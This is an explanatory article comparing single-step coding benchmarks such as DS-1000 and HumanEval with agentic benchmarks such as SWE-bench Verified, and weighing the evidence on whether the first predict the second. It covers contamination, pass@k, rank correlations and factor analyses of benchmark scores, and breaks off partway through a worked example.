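# Do single-step coding benchmarks predict how well AI agents work on their own?

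## What the two kinds of coding benchmark ask a model to do

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic way of marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI companies quote the scores when they release a new model. In most early benchmarks, a prompt describes a short piece of code, the model writes it, and a program runs tests on it. Benchmarks like these are single-step, meaning that the prompt contains everything the model needs and one answer decides the score.

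Programmers now also give models whole jobs. A model working as an agent takes many actions in a row on a computer, such as listing the files in a folder, opening one, changing a line, running the program, reading the error message and deciding what to do next. An agentic benchmark puts the model in an environment where it can do this, and scores the state of that environment when the model finishes. These tests look more like paid work than short tests do, but they cost more to build and run, so it would be convenient if the short tests gave the same information. A model that writes good ten-line functions may or may not be able to fix a bug on its own in a project of several thousand files. Researchers disagree about how well the first skill predicts the second.

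### DS-1000, a single-step benchmark

DS-1000 tests whether a model can write short pieces of data-science code in Python. Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted problems that people really have, so they took questions from StackOverflow, a website where programmers post questions and vote on the answers. They sampled 4,500 popular questions, each with at least one vote, a thousand views and an accepted answer, and rated them for usefulness, clarity, difficulty and whether a program could check the answer. They kept 451, covering seven libraries (collections of ready-made code). Of the final thousand problems, 291 use Pandas, for tables, and 220 use NumPy, for arrays of numbers. The rest use Matplotlib (charts), SciPy (scientific computing) or one of three machine-learning libraries, Scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch.

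A question from a web forum may leave out the data or the form the answer should take, so Lai and colleagues wrote runnable code around each problem to make it a usable test item. This code imports the library, creates the table or array in question and fixes the name of the variable that should hold the result. They also repaired the reference solutions. For one Pandas question, the reply with the most votes didn't address part of what the questioner had asked for. Five of the authors spent about 1,200 hours on the whole job.

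A bigger worry was that models could answer from memory. StackOverflow is public and language models train on public text, so a model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem. Researchers call the presence of test material in the training data contamination. To measure how much it could affect results, Lai and colleagues took 20 exercises from numpy-100, a collection that people have copied thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub. Codex-002, an OpenAI model and the strongest they tested, solved 72.5% of them. The researchers then changed the exercises in ways that would keep the difficulty the same for a human. Codex-002 solved 50.8% when they changed only the wording, and 23.6% when they also changed the solution, for example by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest. With the solution changed, it still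 gave the answer to the original exercise in 36% of cases.

Lai and colleagues therefore included altered problems in DS-1000, which has 451 original problems, 152 rewordings, 235 versions with a changed solution and 162 versions deliberately made harder. Rewording lowered Codex-002's score by 3.4 percentage points and changing the solution lowered it by 9.0, both much smaller drops than on numpy-100. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to there being fewer copies of the DS-1000 problems on the web.

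The finished prompt averages about 140 words of description and nine lines of code, and the reference solution is under four lines long. The prompt comes in two modes. In insertion mode, the model fills a gap given the code before and after it. In completion mode, the model gets only the code before the gap, and the prompt describes in words whatever the later code would have shown, such as the name of the result variable. Codex-002 scored 43.3% in insertion mode and 39.2% in completion mode, so even within a single-step test, the layout of the prompt changes the score by a few points.

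An automatic check, called a verifier, marks each answer by running it on test inputs and comparing the output with the correct one. Exact comparison doesn't suit every problem. One problem requires random numbers that follow a given distribution, and since two correct programs will produce different numbers, the verifier applies a statistical test to the sample. About a fifth of the problems also restrict the code itself. If the questioner wants a fast NumPy operation, for example, the verifier rejects a slow loop that produces the same numbers. Each problem has only 1.6 tests on average, but when Lai and colleagues checked 2,800 answers from Codex-002 by hand, they found that only 1.8% of the accepted answers were wrong and 0.5% of the rejected ones were right.

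The best score in 2022 was 43.3%, and the weakest of the five models scored 7.4%. *DomAgent* (2026) reports 51.0% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. More recent figures come from the public leaderboard for *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for scientific agents that uses 900 of the thousand problems for scoring. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) gives the leaderboard's scores as of 20 November 2026. A single call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed by a step that tidies up the answer's format, scored 73.7%, while agents that run and compare several candidate answers reached up to 87.3%. GPT-5.4 already has several successors, so a single call to a current model would probably score higher than 73.7%.

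Some single-step benchmarks are still hard for models. *DevBench* (2026) contains code-completion tasks in six programming languages, and no model in its results, including recent frontier models, scores above 44%.

### HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and the pass@k measure

HumanEval and MBPP are also single-step benchmarks that come up often in this debate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper by OpenAI researchers, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks. The model reads a description of about 23 words on average and writes a function of about six lines that must pass seven or eight tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 problems with even shorter descriptions.

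LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-LCB* that LiveCodeBench also filters problems by release date, so a tester can leave out any that might have been in a model's training data. DS-1000 deals with the same risk by disguising old problems.

Scores on these tests usually appear as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes. A model chooses its words partly at random, and the same prompt can give a different program each time. The tester therefore collects n answers to each task, counts the number c that pass, and calculates how often a random handful of k answers would include a correct one. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) writes the estimate as

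$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction divides the number of ways to pick k failed answers by the number of ways to pick any k of the n answers. The E means an average over all tasks.

If a model writes ten programs for a task and three of them pass, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 for k = 1, which is the ordinary success rate. For k = 2 it gives 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53, and for k = 5 it gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Calculating 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ from the success rate instead gives only about 0.83 for k = 5, because it treats the ten programs as if one could draw the same failure twice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

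Real scores rise more slowly with k than this example suggests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists HumanEval scores for Codex-12B, an early OpenAI model, of 28.81% at pass@1, 46.81% at pass@10 and 72.31% at pass@100. If the model had a 28.81% chance of solving every task on each try, its pass@10 score would have been about 97%. Its chances must have differed greatly between tasks, with some it nearly always solved and many it almost never did.

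Pass@k for k above 1 also gives the model help that a working agent lacks, because the verifier checks all k answers and finds any correct one. An agent can make many attempts too, but it has to choose which one to submit. Pass@1 is therefore the natural score to compare with an agentic score.

### A run on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the agentic benchmark that AI companies have quoted most often. It contains 500 real repairs to twelve popular Python projects on GitHub (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). For each task, the model receives the project's repository (the folder with all its code) as it stood before a developer made the repair, and the "issue" in which a user reported the fault. It does not receive the developer's solution or the tests the developer wrote for it. Three annotators checked each task for a clear issue and reasonable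 tests, though Brand and Denain still estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file. It needs a harness (sometimes called a "scaffold"), the software that connects it to the computer. The harness sends the model the issue and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model writes the next command. This loop continues until the model submits its work or hits a limit on steps or cost. The full record of commands and outputs is called the trajectory.

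A run might go as follows. The issue here is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.

1. The model reads the issue. A user complains that when a table has no rows, the library exports it as an empty file without column headings. The user includes a three-line example and says nothing about where the fault might be.
2. It searches the repository for the name of the export function and gets forty matches in eleven files.
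3. It opens the likeliest file. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, shows 100 lines at a time, so the model scrolls until it finds a line that stops the function early if the table is empty.
4. It edits the file so that the function writes the headings before it stops.
5. It runs the user's example, which now works, and then the project's existing tests. Two tests that used to pass now fail, because the export to Excel relies on the same function and now writes its headings twice.
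6. It opens the Excel code, makes the change narrower and runs the tests again. They all pass.
7. It submits. The harness saves the difference between the old and the new state of the repository as a "patch".

The verifier then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and runs two groups of tests. The Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The Pass-to-Pass tests passed before and should still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. An agent that stopped after step 4 would have fixed the fault in the issue but scored nothing, because it would have failed the second group. The trajectory doesn't affect the score, so an agent that works clumsily still gets full marks if its patch passes.

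The tasks involve little code. The annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the project would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Brand and Denain found that the developers' own fixes in the quickest group changed five lines on average, slightly more than the 3.6 lines of a typical DS-1000 solution. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the average number of changed files at 1.3 across the benchmark. The two benchmarks differ mostly in what the agent has to do besides writing code, which is to find the lines that need changing and then find out what else the change affects.

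An agentic score measures a model and its harness together, because the harness determines what the model can see and do. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed tasks only because they called their harness's tools incorrectly. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, three OpenAI models run in the company's own harness, Codex, and all the others run in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the ranking compares combinations of model and harness. When the SWE-bench team updated its leaderboard in early 2026, it instead ran the current models through one common harness (Willison, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 2026). That makes the models easier to compare, though the common harness may suit some models better than others.

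Terminal-Bench is similar but covers a wider range of tasks, which need not involve a repository or a bug. The agent gets a written instruction, such as to compile a program or set up a server, and a command line on a sealed-off computer. The verifier checks the state of that computer afterwards.

### The same need, posed both ways

Borthwick prints a DS-1000 problem that makes a good comparison. Someone has a table in Pandas and wants one row per group, with the colour of the group kept and all the value columns added up. The code should work however many value columns there are. The prompt contains this table, already loaded under the name `df`:

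| group | group_color | val1 | val2 | val3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | green | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A | green | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A | green | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| B | blue | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | blue | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The prompt also says that the answer belongs in a variable called `result`. Three lines are enough:

```python
values = [c for c in df.columns if c.startswith("val")]
rules = {"group_color": "first", **{c: "sum" for c in values}}
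result = df.groupby("group").agg(rules)
```

Group A comes out as green, 10, 14 and 6, and group B as blue, 9, 12 and 6. The reference solution works slightly differently, keeping the first entry of every text column and adding up all the remaining columns.

Now imagine that the same person works for a chain of shops, gives an agent access to a folder, and asks it to add the regional totals for March to the monthly report. The folder has no documentation. It contains `march.csv` and `march_v2.csv`, a spreadsheet called `regions.xlsx`, a script called `build_report.py`, and the finished reports for January and February. The two sales files differ in a dozen rows. Both identify shops only by number, so the agent has to open the spreadsheet to learn which region each shop belongs to and which colour each region has in the report. One sales column is headed `ret`, which might mean returned goods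 that the agent should perhaps subtract. To find out, the agent has to read the script or recalculate February both ways and see which result matches the finished report. At the end, a verifier checks the totals in the March report.

The Pandas step is the same as before, so a model that solved the DS-1000 item can presumably write it. But that item's reference solution would produce a faulty report here, because it adds up every column that is not text, including the shop numbers. The rule was safe in DS-1000 because the prompt showed all the columns and guaranteed that the numeric ones were values to add.

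| | DS-1000 prompt | Folder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One table, already loaded | Two rival sales files and a spreadsheet to join to them |
| Meaning of the columns | Stated in the question | Only in the script and the old reports |
| Operation | Keep the colour, add up the values | "Regional totals" |
| Form of the result | A variable called `result` | A layout that the script expects |
| Software | Library imported, version fixed | Whatever the computer has |
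| End of the task | After one answer | When the agent decides that it has finished |

The agent does have one advantage, which is that it can run its code, see that the shop numbers have turned into nonsense totals, and correct the mistake. A model that takes DS-1000 in its original form never sees what its code outputs. But a model can be allowed to run code without also having to search. Bragg and colleagues give their agents a notebook for running Python on DS-1000, so the agents can test their answers but still have nothing to look for.

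### What it means for one benchmark to predict another

Studies of this question mostly report a rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests put the same models in the same order. The usual version is Spearman's ρ (rho). It runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, through 0, for no relation, to 1, for identical orders. Take five invented models:

| Model | Single-step score | Rank | Agentic score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
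|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 85% | 2 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 80% | 3 | 30% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 4 | 35% | 3 | 1 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 10% | 5 | 0 |

When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6S / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of models and S is the sum of the last column. Here, ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Five models are too few for this ρ to be strong evidence that the two benchmarks agree. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and eight of those give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree this well about one time in fifteen. If model A alone fell to last place on the agentic test and the other four kept their single-step order, ρ would drop to 0. Leaving out the weak model E would lower ρ to 0.6. The correlation will tend to be higher in a study that includes many weak models than in one limited to the leading models, even if both use the same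 two benchmarks.

A buyer choosing among several models cares about their order, so ρ is the right measure for that purpose. In the example, a buyer who relied on the single-step test would have made the minor mistake of picking A, when B is the better agent by five points.

ρ ignores the distances between models, so it doesn't measure how well one can predict whether a model will solve half of its tasks or a third of them. A straight line through the five points above gives C an agentic score of about 40%, but its actual score is 30%. Scores can be hard to predict even when the order is perfect, for instance if agentic scores stay near zero until the single-step score passes 80% and then rise sharply.

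A developer who trains models instead wants to know whether improvement on one test causes improvement on the other. Suppose the makers of E train it on thousands of short Pandas problems and raise its single-step score from 60% to 85%. On the line, 85% corresponds to an agentic score of about 47%, but E's agentic score may well stay at 10%. The five models differ in size, training data and much else, and any of these differences could have raised both scores even if the short problems contributed nothing. To find out, the developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the short problems and one without, and run both as agents.

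## The view that isolated coding tasks do not predict agent performance

Some researchers argue that single-step coding tests can't show which models will make good agents, because agents need abilities that these tests don't require.

### The argument

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in the NVIDIA paper *Before They Can Solve*, write that single-step tasks "sidestep the core capability we care about", by which they mean keeping track of a repository that changes over many tool calls. An agent halfway through a repair has already edited some files, and to interpret the next error message it needs to keep track of what it changed and why. If it loses track, it may undo its own work or search for a fault that it introduced itself. A model answers each HumanEval or DS-1000 problem in a single step, so it has no earlier changes to track.

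Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, put more weight on feedback. An agent makes a plan, acts on it, sees the result and adjusts the plan, and a static question tests none of this. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the company Tessl (2026) add, in *Position*, that a short test measures only the model, which is one part of an agent. They point out that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on Terminal-Bench differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on the harness.

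If agent tasks differed from short coding tasks only in length, short tests could still predict which models do better. Suppose one model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps and another on 2%. Over fifty steps, the first finishes about 60% of its tasks and the second about 36%. A short test would show a gap of one point and the agentic test a gap of more than twenty, but both would rank the first model higher. Short tests would get the order wrong only if the models that are best at short code were often not the best at the other abilities agent work requires, which is an empirical question.

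### Two early observations

The first evidence cited for this view was a large drop in scores. In July 2023, Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) announcement reported a HumanEval score of 71.2% for the new model. Three months later, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was later drawn. Claude 2 was the best model in the first results, and it resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 issues, or about 45. GPT-4-turbo resolved 1.31% and ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%.

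None of these models was working as an agent, however. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, far too many for a prompt, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files that resembled the issue. The model then wrote a single patch from those files. In almost half of the tasks, a search with room for 27,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read) found none of the files that needed changing.

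Jimenez and colleagues also gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the developers had changed. It resolved 4.8% of the issues, and 5.9% when the researchers cut those files down to the lines around the correct change. So Claude 2 failed at nearly all the tasks even when it didn't have to find the relevant files. It can't have failed because it lost track of a changing repository, since there were no tool calls and the repository never changed. Some failures were quite basic, as fewer than half of Claude 2's patches in the main experiment were in a form that the standard patch program could apply.

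The fall from 71% to 2% also doesn't show whether the two benchmarks rank models differently. SWE-bench was much harder than HumanEval for every model in 2023, but it could still have ranked them in the same order.

OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, includes 18 coding problems of the kind the company sets in job interviews. The model solved 92% of them, but OpenAI warns that such questions represent about an hour's work while real research takes months or years, so strong interview results may not carry over to longer tasks. The model scored 0% on another test, in which it worked as an agent and had to reproduce changes that OpenAI's employees had made to the company's own code.

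That zero probably exaggerates the difference. OpenAI suspects o3-mini had trouble using its tools, because it kept calling a command-line tool that didn't exist, even after repeated corrections. Using tools correctly is part of an agent's job, but a different harness might have avoided the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 39% in one harness, and a slightly different version scored 61% in another.

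In the same card, o3-mini did better than OpenAI's earlier model o1 on the interview problems but worse on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 39% and o1 scored 48% in the same harness. This is a single pair of models, and the card gives no score for o1 in the harness where o3-mini scored above 39%.

### Ten base checkpoints and their releases

Yu and colleagues compared more models, focusing on a decision developers face partway through making one. Pre-training on huge amounts of text produces a base checkpoint, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions or use tools. Further training turns it into a post-trained model, the form that people use. Post-training an agent is expensive, so a developer with several base checkpoints wants to know in advance which will produce the best agent.

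Base checkpoints can hardly operate a harness, so developers evaluate them with single-step tests instead of running them as agents. When Yu and colleagues ran six base checkpoints as agents on SWE-bench Verified, five solved no tasks. The sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B, solved 20.2%, although its finished version ranks only fourth among the six.

Qin and colleagues found a weak correlation between base models' scores on EvalPlus, which combines HumanEval and MBPP with stricter tests, and the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, predicted SWE-bench Verified results no better. Six of their models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

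Yu and colleagues used six single-step tests and ten pairs of models. The base checkpoint had to be public in each case, so closed models such as Claude and GPT are missing. The finished models scored as follows:

| Post-trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Hy3 | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 34.8% |
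| Nemotron-Ultra | 70.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 69.2% | 48.3% |
| Nemotron-Super | 60.5% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-IT | 52.0% | 39.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 38.8% | 6.7% |

The next table shows how well the base checkpoints' single-step scores agree with these results. It gives the rank correlation ρ and Pearson's r, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line and so also reflects the size of the differences between models' scores.

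| Single-step benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, r | SWE-bench Verified, ρ | Terminal-Bench 2.1, r | Terminal-Bench 2.1, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.369 | −0.394 | −0.650 | −0.571 |
| MBPP | 0.151 | 0.091 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval-I | 0.473 | 0.394 | 0.287 | 0.201 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.523 | 0.455 | 0.429 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval-O | 0.814 | 0.758 | 0.618 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench | 0.690 | 0.830 | 0.557 | 0.505 |

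HumanEval and MBPP, the two tests in which a model writes a short function from a description, did not predict how these ten checkpoints ranked on the two agentic benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. RepoBench predicted the order on SWE-bench Verified about as well as Terminal-Bench did, but it was much worse at predicting the order on Terminal-Bench. The two agentic benchmarks have a ρ of 0.83 with each other. The correlation is not higher mainly because Kimi and Gemma each have very different ranks on the two benchmarks.

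DS-1000 is not in the table. Yu and colleagues mention it as a benchmark of the same type but have no scores for it.

### What CRUXEval and RepoBench test

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests models on reading code instead of writing it. It uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, simple enough for a good programmer to work through in about a minute. In the output version, CRUXEval-O, the model is given a function and an input and has to predict the output. In the input version, CRUXEval-I, it is given the function and an output and has to find any input that would produce that output.

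One of the functions removes every "a" from the end of a text and then every "e" from the end of what is left. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the text ends in "e", so the first step removes nothing and the second removes the two e's. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as though the function removed the a's after the e's. To get this right, a model has to follow a value through each line in order. Yu and colleagues think this kind of reasoning is closer to repairing a repository than writing a new function is. It could also be a very small version of keeping track of changing code, the ability they say short tests leave out.

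This explanation has a weakness. Among the models Gu and colleagues tested, scores on the two versions were strongly correlated, which suggests that they measure much the same ability. Yet in the study by Yu and colleagues, the output version has a ρ of 0.758 with SWE-bench Verified and the input version only 0.394. The difference may have a real cause, but with ten models it could easily be chance.

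*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) tests code completion in projects with several files. It takes recent Python and Java projects from GitHub and removes single lines for the model to predict. The model is given up to 30 of the lines before the gap, along with relevant code from other files. Yu and colleagues used the hardest setting, in which the missing line is the first in its file to use a function or class defined in another file. The model can't copy an earlier use, so it has to work out the correct call from the other file's code.

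An agent on SWE-bench needs this ability too, because its patch has to fit code that other people wrote in other files. RepoBench is the only one of the six tests that involves a repository, which may be why it did best. Even so, the model writes only one line, never runs it and has no earlier actions to remember. If the order on RepoBench does match the order on SWE-bench Verified this closely, then much of the difference between these models comes from how well they read a codebase, which a single prompt can measure. This would count against the strong form of the view, which holds that only tests with many steps can be informative.

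### How much ten models can show

Even with ten models, one exception can greatly change ρ. If two tests ranked nine of the models in the same order, but the tenth came first on one test and last on the other, ρ would be 0.45, the same as LiveCodeBench's figure.

Yu and colleagues publish no margins of error, but one can estimate them. Fisher's transformation turns a correlation into a number z whose random error hardly depends on how strong the correlation is:

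$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{95% interval for } z:\; z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With n = 10 models, the margin is 0.74. HumanEval's ρ of −0.394 gives z = −0.42 and so an interval from −1.16 to 0.32. Converting the two ends back into correlations gives −0.82 and 0.31. The same calculation for all six tests gives:

| Single-step benchmark | 95% interval for ρ, SWE-bench Verified | 95% interval for ρ, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
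|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.82 to 0.31 | −0.88 to 0.09 |
| MBPP | −0.57 to 0.68 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| CRUXEval-I | −0.31 to 0.82 | −0.49 to 0.74 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.24 to 0.84 | −0.32 to 0.82 |
| CRUXEval-O | 0.25 to 0.94 | −0.16 to 0.87 |
| RepoBench | 0.42 to 0.96 | −0.18 to 0.86 |

These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula is meant for Pearson's r and slightly understates the uncertainty of rank correlations. It also assumes the ten models are independent, but three are NVIDIA's Nemotron models and two are from DeepSeek, and models from the same developer tend to be similar.

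HumanEval's intervals include zero, so its negative correlation is not evidence that skill at short functions makes a model a worse agent. The data are still evidence against HumanEval being a good predictor for checkpoints like these, since a ρ above 0.31 with SWE-bench Verified would fit them poorly. The evidence on MBPP, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-I is much weaker, because each could have a ρ anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong. RepoBench probably predicts SWE-bench Verified better than HumanEval does, since their intervals don't overlap. But RepoBench's ρ of 0.830 is the highest of six uncertain estimates, and the highest in such a group tends to be too high. On Terminal-Bench, every interval includes zero.

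Yu and colleagues call the correlations descriptive and warn against reading much into the difference between any two rows. They note that the comparison is not controlled, since different companies post-trained the ten models and the agentic scores come from different harnesses. They think CRUXEval-O and RepoBench contain real information and that a developer with nothing better should use them. Their main complaint about single-step tests is that the correlations vary so much that nobody could have known in advance which test to trust. They attribute part of the weakness of HumanEval and MBPP as predictors to narrow score ranges, though RepoBench's scores were even closer together than MBPP's. Yu and colleagues are also proposing their own test, so weak results for the existing ones help their case.

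### Base checkpoints and finished models

The study compares each base checkpoint's single-step score with the agentic score of the model it later became. It has no single-step scores for finished models, so it can't show whether a finished model's HumanEval score predicts how well that model works as an agent, which is what a buyer wants to know.

Two of the study's other results make it likely that some test of a base checkpoint could predict how the models rank after post-training. Yu and colleagues gave three of the base checkpoints identical further training, and the resulting models ranked in the same order on SWE-bench Verified as the public releases, though they scored 7 to 10 points lower. The short tests that they cut from agent runs also reached a ρ of 0.87 to 0.96 on the same ten checkpoints. The base checkpoints therefore differed in ways that predicted the final order but that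 HumanEval and MBPP did not detect.

The correlation might be stronger for finished models, because a base checkpoint can lose points on a short test for reasons that post-training removes, such as continuing to write after the function is complete. It might also be weaker, because post-training can raise a HumanEval score without improving much else. Gu and colleagues report that further training on data generated by OpenAI's GPT models raised Code Llama 34B's HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but the resulting model, WizardCoder 34B, did no better than Code Llama on CRUXEval. Phi-1, a small model that also learned from GPT-generated data, beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval. Among models without such training, higher HumanEval scores did tend to go with higher CRUXEval scores.

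## The view that scores on all benchmarks move together

Yu and colleagues compared ten base checkpoints on six coding tests. Researchers who compare more models on a wider mix of tests usually find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, including those on quite different subjects. On this view, a few underlying abilities account for nearly all scores. An agentic score would then measure the same abilities as other tests, so a set of cheap tests could replace it.

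### Predicting GPT-4's agentic scores from short tests

Researchers had already noticed that one factor accounts for most of the differences between models on popular leaderboards. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to predict agentic scores. They collected the scores of 77 base models on eight short tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, truthfulness, language understanding and programming. The only programming test was HumanEval.

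They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If one number per model were enough to reproduce all its scores, the first component would account for 100% of the variation. It accounted for nearly 80%, and the first three together for about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all eight tests, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

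To predict a model's score on some other test, Ruan and colleagues combine its values on the three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃:

$$\text{predicted score} = \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, so the formula can fit scores that stay near zero in weak models and then rise steeply. The weights β and the constant α come from fitting the formula to models whose scores on the other test are known.

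Ruan and colleagues tried this on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks, using chat models instead of base models. They fitted the formula to the weaker 90% of the models and predicted the scores of the rest, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close to the real scores, although the held-out models scored more than ten points higher than the models in the fit. HumanEval had a large weight in the formula for both benchmarks.

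This suggests that agent work does not depend on a wholly separate ability, but the evidence is three predictions about two models. GPT-4 was also far ahead of the small open models that made up much of the comparison, so almost any reasonable test would have ranked it first.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of benchmark results, calculated the rank correlation between every pair in a set of benchmarks (17 by its summary, 15 by its description of the method). The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so sharing a category made only a modest difference. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, so these figures don't directly show how well single-step tests predict agentic ones.

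*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) more directly compares combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with success on the retail part of τ²-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests for a shop. The correlation (ρ) across 20 models was 0.60. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.82, so the relation is probably real but could be weak or strong. A test with no code and no actions can therefore give some information about how well a model works as an agent.

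Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also used principal component analysis and found one dominant component, which accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Its main benchmarks all have positive weights of similar size, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions) and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Half is much less than the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found, but Epoch AI used more varied benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores.

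The second component has positive weights for agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company (office work) and OSWorld (operating a desktop computer). It has negative weights for vision tests and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. GPT-5 scores lowest. The component is only borderline statistically significant. If it is real, two models with the same general capability can differ in how good they are as agents, and a test of general capability won't show which is the better agent.

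The number of factors also depends on the tests and the method. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, and a buyer could generally use short tests to rank agents. In the contingent world, though, those tests would misrank agents from any developer who improved one ability and neglected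 the others. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### Filling in a missing score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, went beyond correlations and tried to predict individual scores. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including 26 benchmarks of agentic work and tool use and 21 of coding. Developers report different benchmarks, so only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) were available. The paper's method, BenchPress, estimates the rest.

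To decide how many factors to use, they hid some of the known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors. The error was smallest with two. In small parts of the table that had no missing scores, two factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to a logit, ln(s / (100 − s)). On this scale 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% becomes about 2. The conversion stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. This makes sense because a model that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its failures.

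The following example uses three invented benchmarks. Each has an average logit across models, a weight for each of the two factors, and a score spread of 1.

| Benchmark | Average logit | Weight, first factor | Weight, second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding test | 1.0 (73%) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics contest | 0.5 (62%) | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Agentic test | −0.5 (38%) | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Suppose model P scores 85% on the coding test and 83% on the mathematics contest, and nobody has run it as an agent. Its logits are 1.73 and 1.59, which are 0.73 and 1.09 above the averages. If g is its value on the first factor and d its value on the second, then

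$$0.9g + 0.4d = 0.73, \qquad 0.9g - 0.4d = 1.09$$

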